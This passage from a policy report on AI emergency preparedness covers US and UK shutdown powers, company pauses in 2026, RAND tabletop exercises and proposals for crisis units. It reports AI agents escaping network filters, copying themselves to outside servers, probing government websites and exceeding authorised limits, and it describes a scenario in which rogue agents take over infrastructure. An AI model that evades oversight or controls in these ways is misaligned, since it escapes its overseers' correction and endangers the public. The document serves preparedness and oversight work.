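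The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign connection. It lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, he could allocate all the capacity at the named data centre to another user, leaving the model nowhere to run. But Congress wrote the act to get things made and delivered, so a court might treat an allocation made only to stop the model as a disguised shutdown order. No court has ruled on such a use. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so lawyers would have to check that they were in force that day.

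The Defense Production Act may be more useful for obtaining information. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the act to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one during an emergency.

Section 706 comes closest to an off switch because it allows the President to close communications facilities. Franklin Roosevelt used it in the Second World War. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but can close wired networks only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Data centres depend on cables, so the stricter condition would probably apply. The statutory definition of wire communication includes related facilities and services, and the government could argue that a data centre is such a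 facility. No president has used the section to shut down part of the internet, and no court has ruled on whether he could.

Proclaiming a threat of war would also be a dangerous response to a software failure. Other governments would hear the proclamation before they understood the President's reasons, and investigators might still be working out whether a state was involved.

An ordinary court order may work better than any of these. In April 2021 the FBI got permission to remove hackers' software from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. It could similarly ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers running a stolen model. However, this requires a crime. Stealing a model is plainly a crime, but if a model copies itself to rented servers without anyone intending it to, prosecutors may be unable to identify an offence or an offender.

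Onwurah told MPs in June that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, but she did not name the legal basis. Export controls are one possibility. The Commerce Department can impose them on a particular company by letter, but they would leave the model running for Americans.

Congress is considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which was at a very early stage in September 2026, according to TechRadar. Until it or a similar law passes, an order against an American company's own malfunctioning model would rest on an untested reading of an older law. A company might obey anyway and sue later. In 1952, Truman held the steel mills for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, and a holding order on an AI system may need to last only a few days.

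### What stopped systems in 2026

Apart from the restriction on Fable 5, companies made the known decisions to stop or delay advanced AI systems in 2026 themselves.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability; some higher-risk training for several weeks |
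| By mid-September | Meta | The launch of a Muse model |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India traced OpenAI's wider pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

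These decisions show that developers will sometimes stop a system even when doing so means a substantial loss. No dispute over statutory powers arose, and the developers' engineers knew which jobs to turn off. OpenAI's staff began stopping the July tests within hours of the alert, faster than many governments could draft an order.

But the companies paused only training, tests and planned releases. A crisis committee might have to ask a company to withdraw its main product from millions of paying customers because of evidence the company disputes. The 2026 cases are weak evidence of how a company would respond. The companies also did not always stop in time. OpenAI let a suspicious test continue two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

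Competition makes refusal more likely. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable from a company that thinks a less careful rival would take its place. A government could ease the problem by asking all the leading developers to pause at once, but one refusal might undo the agreement.

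The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not settle what happens if a company refuses a government order. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The reported commitments include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might notice a weak shutdown procedure before an emergency, but having one does not commit a company to switch off a system when the government asks. Amazon and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing, did not sign.

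The government may also be less willing to stop than the developer. Trump said that month that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A developer that wanted to stop could come under pressure to continue, particularly if the armed forces used its model.

Britain depends even more on goodwill, because the leading developers are mostly foreign. In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate where necessary but asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, according to Tech.eu. In an emergency, his officials would probably call the developer and the White House before looking for a British law. That is sensible because an American company is more likely to act on a request that its own government supports. But if Washington opposed a shutdown, Britain could do little beyond its own data centres and networks.

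For the first few hours, a crisis body can reasonably rely on a developer that controls the system and agrees that it is dangerous. The body should ask the developer for a specific action by a specific time. While it waits, it should have lawyers prepare an order in case the developer refuses, wants protection from its customers' claims, or switches the system back on too soon.

Cooperation works least well when the developer no longer controls the model, as when the weights have been stolen or anyone can download them. The government would then need help from the company hosting the model, which might be a small firm abroad that had signed no accord and had never spoken to either government. Police in that country could order the firm to disconnect the servers, if they agreed to help.

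## What crisis exercises have shown

Few AI emergencies have reached the top of government, so exercises are the best evidence of how department heads would handle one. Most are tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to a fictional crisis. The research organisation RAND has published the most detailed results, including some from an exercise in which the Principals Committee faces a loss of control over an AI system.

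### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players took the roles of Principals Committee members, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run had two turns. In each turn, an expert briefed the players, who then asked questions, discussed options from their fictional staffs and agreed on advice for the President.

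The crisis in the exercise begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn starts a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

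Fifty people took part.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The fourth run was the only one played entirely by officials. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had been a principal. RAND also looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or who had shown an interest in it, so the players probably knew more about AI than a real committee would.

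### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
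| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

The players saw the responses to China and to a rogue agent as incompatible. The US could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help to shut down infected networks. The players also worried about a second attack, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. This is dangerous because fear of another attack gives them a reason to act quickly even though they have reason to wait until they know who attacked.

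The players therefore looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be right whoever was responsible. They named:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Isolating data centres is probably the only one of these measures that could make much difference on the day of an emergency. Strengthening defences usually takes weeks or months, and a plan to neutralise robots has no effect until someone carries it out. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what governments should prepare than what a committee could order in its first hour.

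### What the players wanted

Many players thought existing capabilities were too weak to handle the first turn, and that an effective response to the second might be nearly impossible.

The first was rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, to find out who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate. They were unsure whether government should build this capability itself or borrow it from AI companies.

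The second was critical infrastructure that could survive such an attack. Many players thought the agents could fatally compromise current systems, so they wanted secure communications, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

The third was a response plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems, tracking them and turning them off. They thought the US had neither worked out such a plan nor built what it would need to carry one out.

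In every run the players also wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They doubted that the US could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems, and they did not know which were most at risk. To decide what to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list includes whole sectors, such as water, but doesn't identify which pumping station to disconnect. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an attacker might already control any switch that worked over a network. Many of the robots might also be imported, so officials would have to deal with manufacturers abroad.

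Some of the players' other ideas show how unfamiliar the problem was. In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups wanted a private channel, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI with China. Players in two groups disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the response.

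Every group's plans for the second turn relied on large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but players in only one run pointed out that the agents might have compromised the phone and internet systems this coordination required.

### How much the exercise can show

Attribution became the main issue partly because the scenario's designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty. The conflict between the two responses to China is stronger evidence because it depends on what the responses involve, so it would still matter if different players had ranked their concerns differently.

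The script had the agents spread by the second turn however well the players did in the first, so the exercise could not show whether decisions such as ordering the isolation of data centres would have helped. The facilitator's job was to draw out discussion, whereas a real National Security Advisor might cut it short or favour one side.

The exercise also didn't compare committees that had a written plan with committees that didn't, so it shows that players wanted a plan, but not that having one would have improved their decisions. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, so even the four runs are hard to compare with each other.

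The exercise tests judgement more than speed, mainly because the players skipped the week in which the attack was traced. A week is a believable time for that work, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. But the players did not have to work through the night, deal with contradictory reports or decide whether to act on a theory that was 60 per cent likely. When they reconvened, they received the right answer, already confirmed.

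RAND aimed to find questions worth studying, and the exercise did that well. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might have rapid attribution or a ready-made playbook to criticise. Comparing those with the original runs would give some idea of whether either helps.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation workshop held in Washington on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Some participants represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China.

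The scenario opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The teams then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, followed by hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can match people at any intellectual task. They had to decide what to believe and how to respond as the scenario changed. The institute concluded that current crisis arrangements may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats.

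That conclusion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The institute does not say how many people took part, what the teams decided or how long they took. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan covering all of them. He may be right, but RAND's no-regret list suggests a more modest plan, covering the few actions that many emergencies require.

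### Later exercises with officials and researchers

RAND expanded its series quickly. By October 2025 its researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says the simulations number in the hundreds.

The later exercises most useful to COBR were three held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes them. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members, which made the groups much closer to a real crisis committee than most of the Robot Insurgency groups.

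In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has government backing, for a wave of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor publicly releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

The officials in the exercise spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. What the players did is stronger evidence than a request for some new capability. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong firm. They had no assessment of which public systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. British ministers could face the same problems.

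*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND exercise, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year and an American company then says it has already done so. Players who thought that the first country to achieve AGI would keep its lead wanted aggressive action, which meant bypassing the government's normal processes. The players' view of how much time they had therefore depended on a judgement about the technology that could be wrong.

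Slow attribution came up again in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven simulated Principals Committee meetings held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers responded to a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response in time to be useful. State and local officials might also have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

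*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. The players' top priority was early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict the AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

Players in RAND's games have repeatedly asked for independent ways to assess AI models. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games about unemployment and the power of AI companies, reports the same request. This repetition is weaker evidence that they are needed than it seems, because the games share a method. RAND's notetakers look for the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players think necessary. People in a fictional catastrophe will nearly always want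 more capabilities, since nobody in a two-hour game has to pay for them or give up something else.

### What governments have rehearsed

The cyber agency CISA ran the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA said more than 50 experts spent four hours on an incident involving an AI-enabled system. The blogger josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, found the exercise worthwhile but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He wanted to know what information each organisation lacked and what would persuade another to provide it. His objection is sensible because a cloud provider and an AI company could both promise to cooperate and still not know which logs the government needed.

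More recent American exercises have concentrated on war with China. On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for half a day to work through a scenario in which an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can defend them. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the aim was to find existing AI tools that could help, and the Army hoped to start trying promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Breaking Defense reported that officials also discussed whether people should supervise defensive AI less closely during a war than in peacetime. The exercise did not test the committees that would direct a national response.

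*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a closed war game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, hosted in July 2026. Members of Congress played American officials during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, and had to choose which networks to defend first and whether moving US forces would deter China or make things worse. The House Committee on Homeland Security said that an AI agent trained on public information about both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks. Such an agent could react to what players do, which RAND's script could not. But the committee published no account of what the members decided, and reporters had to leave before play began.

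The companies also rehearse, but the only public accounts of this are in the press. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages power, water or financial systems. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios. If the companies and the government rehearse separately, neither will find out whether its plan depends on something the other can't do.

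Britain's largest planned exercise, Albiston Shadow, will involve ministers and hundreds of officials over several days in 2027. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* describes it as a test of the response to cyber and other national security threats. The government is keeping the scenario secret, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack in biggest defence drill* (2026). It could include an AI incident, but the announcement does not confirm this. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, but the account in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* does not mention an exercise for them.

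British planners have experience of live exercises, in which people carry out their tasks for real. In February 2025 more than 120 people from the armed forces, police and government spent three days rehearsing the response to a major terrorist attack. They opened a coordination centre and sent personnel to 11 sites, according to the UK government's *UK response to national security emergency tested through nationwide exercise*. A live exercise can reveal that a convoy takes two hours longer than the plan assumes, which a tabletop exercise cannot. In an equivalent exercise for AI, a duty officer would ring a cloud provider at 3 am and ask its engineers to suspend a test account.

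### What a better test would measure

Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* collects advice from firms that run exercises for companies. They recommend deciding beforehand how to measure success, such as by response time and whether staff alert the right people. They also suggest adding obstacles, such as broken tools or, in one consultant's example, a chief information officer stuck in a lift.

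The first is the time to an initial assessment, measured from when a company telephones the government to when the committee has a written answer to three questions: which model is involved, who is running it and whether it is still acting. Government analysts would work from realistic logs, some missing or misleading. Judges would also have to score accuracy, or teams would learn to guess quickly. A good test would be to have the developer say it had stopped every copy when one was still running, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

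The second is the time to a lawful order, which would run from the committee's decision to stop a system until an engineer receives an instruction that the company's lawyers accept. Real lawyers would have to find the legal power, draft the order and reach somebody entitled to sign it, while others played the company and looked for reasons to refuse. Players who say "we shut it down" in a tabletop exercise skip these steps.

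The third is the harm done while the attribution is wrong. The organisers would give the committee an early report that blames the wrong party, then correct it some hours later. RAND's findings suggest which errors to look for.

| The committee believes | The truth | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| China attacked | An AI agent is out of control | It threatens a country whose help it needs |
| An AI agent is out of control | China attacked | It gives the attacker details of American networks |
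| Terrorists attacked | An AI agent is out of control | It hunts for people while the agent spreads |

Judges could count the steps the committee could not undo, record how long it took to reverse the others after the correction, and check whether it had taken the no-regret actions in the meantime. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides questions for choosing among diplomatic, financial, legal and military responses to AI-enabled attacks. Judges could use these questions to see which options a committee had dismissed before it had good evidence.

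The exercise should also start before anyone has declared a crisis, because the European officials had trouble recognising one. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed five warning levels for loss of control. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products already in use. Organisers could send increasingly serious reports and record when somebody calls a meeting. One report could describe an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where a controlled test damaged a real company, because officials could reasonably disagree about its level.

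Finding out whether a playbook helps would take many more runs. Players in the same room influence each other, so each run counts as only one observation, however many people attend. If half of the committees without a playbook took a serious step against the wrong country, and only a fifth of those with one did, researchers would need about 40 committees of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That would take about 1,000 players at the average size of the Robot Insurgency runs. RAND could perhaps manage this over a few years with analysts and former officials, but no government could do it with ministers.

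Ministers and department heads can't spend days on every exercise. Planners could test parts of the response separately, with an unannounced telephone drill for duty officers, a two-day exercise for analysts and lawyers, and a two-hour meeting for the principals that uses the analysts' own assessment. If the analysts blamed the wrong country, the principals would have to work with that mistake.

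## Proposals for new technical crisis units

Players in RAND's exercises repeatedly asked for plans and analysts that the government did not have. Researchers and former officials have proposed several ways to supply them, from adding a few pages to a cyber plan to creating a council of AI companies and intelligence chiefs that meets weekly. Both governments also created new AI bodies in late 2026.

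The designs are easiest to compare using the earlier case of a model that copies itself to rented servers. Suppose the company calls the government at 9 am.

| Design | What it could do in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|
| AI annex to existing cyber plans | Tell the duty officer whom to call, what to ask and which holding actions to take |
| Planning cell in the NSC or Cabinet Office | Give leaders a prepared list of options and adapt it to the facts |
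| Standing technical unit on call | Talk to the developer's engineers, read the logs and write a first assessment |
| Reserve of outside specialists | Supply a few experts by the evening and relief shifts from the second day |
| Senior political body | Settle disputes between departments and put pressure on the company's chief executive |

### Adding AI to existing cyber plans

An annex would take the least new work because both countries already have plans for computer incidents. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that AI companies and experts help CISA update its incident response playbooks. It also recommends that people from the AI industry join the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an exchange for warnings about AI threats.

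Wasil and colleagues suggest that such a plan could contain flowcharts, contact details for AI companies and computing providers, and guidance on the most important first steps. They draw partly on the US transport department's emergency guidebook. A firefighter who reaches an overturned tanker looks up the number on its side to find out how far to keep people back. With an AI version, a duty officer who heard that a copy of a model had left the company would turn to a page with instructions to have the cloud provider freeze the account, save the logs and call CAISI.

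This could save an hour or two in the escaped-copy case. It would help less with an event that doesn't look like a cyber incident, such as a user getting a workable recipe for a pathogen. An annex also needs someone responsible for keeping it current. CAISI had at least three heads in 2026, so a contact list from the spring would have been wrong by the autumn.

China has taken this approach further than the US or Britain. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention or preparation, watching for early signs, response, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the national cybersecurity standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and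 propose technical and policy steps for each phase. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

A shared scale is useful because officials can see from the level a company reports how seriously it takes the incident. But the guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, and Zhang and colleagues say China's AI rules so far mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and deal less with catastrophes. The registration rules cover services offered to the public, so they might not cover a model in internal testing, like most of those in the Hugging Face attack.

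Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what they would do if that happened. This would fill in the first two phases, which matter most if a model can cause harm before anyone responds. Their work compares written rules, so it is not evidence of how Chinese officials would perform in a real AI emergency.

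### A small planning cell

Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency preparedness office to address three weaknesses they see in the federal system. First, the government may not detect a threat, because an employee who is worried about a model doesn't know whom to tell. Second, a junior official who receives the warning may not know how to pass it up, and a senior one may not see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security problem. Third, even if the warning reaches top officials, nobody may have planned a response.

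The office would employ people with backgrounds in AI, risk management, emergency planning and defence. They would forecast dangerous AI capabilities, keep in regular contact with developers, write emergency plans and, in a crisis, alert the President's advisers. The proposal is based on the pandemic preparedness office that Congress created after COVID-19. One weakness of this precedent is that a president can leave the office without a director.

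CNAS proposes a lighter option, a working group led jointly by the NSC and the White House science office. It would report regularly to Congress and prepare contingency plans for AI scenarios so that the government could change policy quickly. A working group is easy to set up, but its members have other jobs. If nobody works on the plans full time, they are likely to be written slowly or not at all.

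A small team also has some support on the political right. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, argues that a few informed analysts could have predicted AI's rising energy demand years ahead, but the government lacked the staff and mandate to do it. This is a fair point about forecasting, though a steady trend is much easier to predict than an accident.

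For a loss of control, Wasil and colleagues list what the government should do within 48 hours: halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. A planning cell would be valuable mainly because it would already know who could lawfully order the halt and have a draft of the order.

The unit would also know about possible complications before an emergency began. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports on a June 2026 presidential memo that requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on. If the escaped model were a version of one that the armed forces used, its developer might hesitate to switch anything off without that approval. Somebody would need to know who can give it and be able to reach that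 person quickly.

### The Ukraine Tiger Team

The NSC has set up a cell like this before. In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence pointed to a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, asked Alexander Bick, the NSC's director for strategic planning, to lead the Tiger Team, a group drawn from several departments. It wrote a playbook of responses to attacks ranging from a limited incursion to a full invasion, and tested it in tabletop exercises, at least one of them with Cabinet officials. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and Joe Biden announced major sanctions the same day.

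The team did not need a statute, a new agency or a permanent budget. Its members already worked for the government, and they had reason to finish because the invasion might come within weeks. This makes the team an attractive model for AI emergencies. A similar group could spend three months writing playbooks for an escaped model, a stolen model and an AI-enabled attack, then leave one or two people to keep them up to date.

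The comparison is limited because the Tiger Team had about three months' warning of a particular event, and satellites could show the Russian army gathering. With an AI model, there might be no warning signs, or only its developer might see them. Many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so planning for the first days helped less in the long war that followed. An AI group could make a similar mistake by preparing for a model to escape when the actual emergency is a theft.

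The group would also need somebody to start it. In 2021 the intelligence justified forming one, and Sullivan had a large enough staff to spare a planner. Since the 2025 cuts, the NSC has had far fewer people to lend. In Britain, AISI's letter about recursive self-improvement would be a reasonable occasion to form the group, and the COBR Unit could host it.

A new cell may study the wrong problem. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer create an analytical cell to monitor China's progress towards advanced AI. The cell may be worth having, but its analysts would not be watching for an emergency first reported by a laboratory in California.

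### A technical unit on call

CNAS proposes making CAISI the federal government's centre of technical expertise on AI and its lead agency for AI risks, with enough funding for both roles. In the escaped-copy case, a CAISI duty team could be talking to the company's engineers before the NSC had scheduled a meeting. The team would ask what the model can do, how it got out, and whether anyone had checked for other copies.

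A call like that goes better if the team has already tested the model. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before its planned release, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But a company may use a model internally for months before that, and if it escaped during that time, CAISI's staff might not have heard of it before the call.

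To deal with this, Wasil and colleagues propose that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, about the most worrying things their models could do. They also propose placing auditors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator does with resident inspectors at power plants. In an emergency, an auditor could talk to the engineers in person before officials elsewhere had joined a call. The main risk is that auditors who spend years in one company start to share its outlook, so the government would have to rotate them.

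They also want at least one emergency hotline to have staff who can recognise an AI threat. Training the staff of existing hotlines at CISA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security would be quicker than opening a new one, and people already know those numbers.

The US has assembled most of the necessary experts before. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists the members as the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the energy department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. Its job was research and joint testing, and it had no emergency role. Whether or not the taskforce still exists, its membership list would be a good start for an on-call rota.

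Money is less of an obstacle in Britain. According to 10 Downing Street, the November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A duty team of 21, enough to staff five desks around the clock, would cost about £3 million a year at an assumed £150,000 per person.

The weakness of this design is that the technical unit lacks authority over other agencies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and can't tell the FBI or the Pentagon what to do, whatever title it holds. AISI has the same problem with British departments. However good a unit's advice is, someone else has to order agencies to act on it.

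### A reserve of outside specialists

Most people who understand the newest models work outside government, and agencies couldn't afford to employ hundreds of them permanently. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) therefore proposes ways to borrow them. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits for the paper, which they wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA.

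The US has several ways to bring in outsiders. But even the faster kinds of federal appointment routinely take three to six months, and a contract helps in a crisis only if it is already in place.

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
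| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They can't do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A, a special hiring authority | Allows a wider range of work | No cost sharing, so people may take a large pay cut |
| Open-ended contract with several suppliers | Once it exists, the agency can order work within weeks | Takes months to set up |

Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and Top Secret access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Many AI researchers in the US can't get a clearance because they aren't citizens. Past drug use rules out or discourages others, which is a particular problem in Silicon Valley. Conflict-of-interest rules could also require researchers who own shares in AI companies to sell them or stay out of the decisions where they would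 be most useful.

The report's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A small office would recruit specialists, obtain their security clearances in advance, and train them with the agencies they would join. They would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up, with job protection like that of military reservists. The government would pay them on the civil service scale, or a higher one if Congress allowed it, and their employers could make up the difference from their usual salaries.

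Reservists would count as special government employees, who can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. At eight hours a day, that is 1,040 hours each, so staffing one desk around the clock for a year would take nine reservists. The limit hardly matters in a short emergency, and anyone who unexpectedly exceeds it keeps the same status until the end of that year.

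Former officials warned the researchers that civilian reserves often fail at coordination because their members come from different institutions and don't know who is in charge. The report suggests joint exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway. Training 100 reservists for three days each time would take 600 working days a year, about as many as two or three full-time staff work.

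Deciding who should run the corps is harder. The White House has the prestige to attract good people, but a new president might close the programme. Homeland Security has experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies told the interviewers they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. CAISI's parent agency has expertise in the field but little money or experience of crises. The report's objection to the energy department is that emergency response isn't its main job. That objection seems the easiest to overcome, because the department has kept a team of nuclear scientists on call for emergencies since the 1970s.

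The Institute for Law & AI also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on a retainer so the government can call on them immediately. Agencies could also add crisis clauses to existing contracts and redirect people who already have security clearance. These steps need no legislation and could begin within months. But contractors may only diagnose problems, advise and carry out repairs. They can't make decisions for the government, and the agency needs enough experts of its own to check their work, so a reserve of contractors can't replace a technical unit inside government.

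A reservist with a clearance and some training might be on a secure call by the afternoon of the first day of a crisis, while an expert the government had to hire from scratch might start three months later.

The companies that employ the reservists pose the most serious difficulty. They would be least willing to lend their staff in an emergency, when they need them too. A company whose own model had caused the trouble might be eager to help, partly to limit the damage to its reputation. Reservists should not advise the government on their own employer's model. The employer's engineers would still have to answer questions as witnesses, but specialists from elsewhere would judge their answers.

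### An AI risks council

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who ran CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council to help the government look for warnings before anyone has to respond. Technical leaders from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would review recent incidents, near misses and new capabilities with senior intelligence and security officials, including the capabilities of Chinese models and models that anyone can download.

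The council would ask which plausible explanation of these signals was most dangerous, and what the government should do now if it were true. Its weekly classified assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario, what was still unknown, and how to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the President.

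Easterly supports her case for the council by citing the attacks of September 2001, when different agencies held pieces of the warning and nobody combined them. She also cites the Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative, which brought competing technology companies together at CISA during her time there. She calls it imperfect and says it lacked a regular rhythm and real consequences. The council would need no new agency or law.

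The weekly council might have helped before the Hugging Face attack, but it would have been little use once the attack started, because the attack lasted three days and could have fallen entirely between two meetings. OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet against the rules 46 days before the attack, and the council would have met at least six times in between. The warning might not have reached the council, since OpenAI's own incident leaders did not recognise the importance of what the agents were doing. The chair would therefore have to ask each company every week which of its systems had broken a limit, however minor the case seemed.

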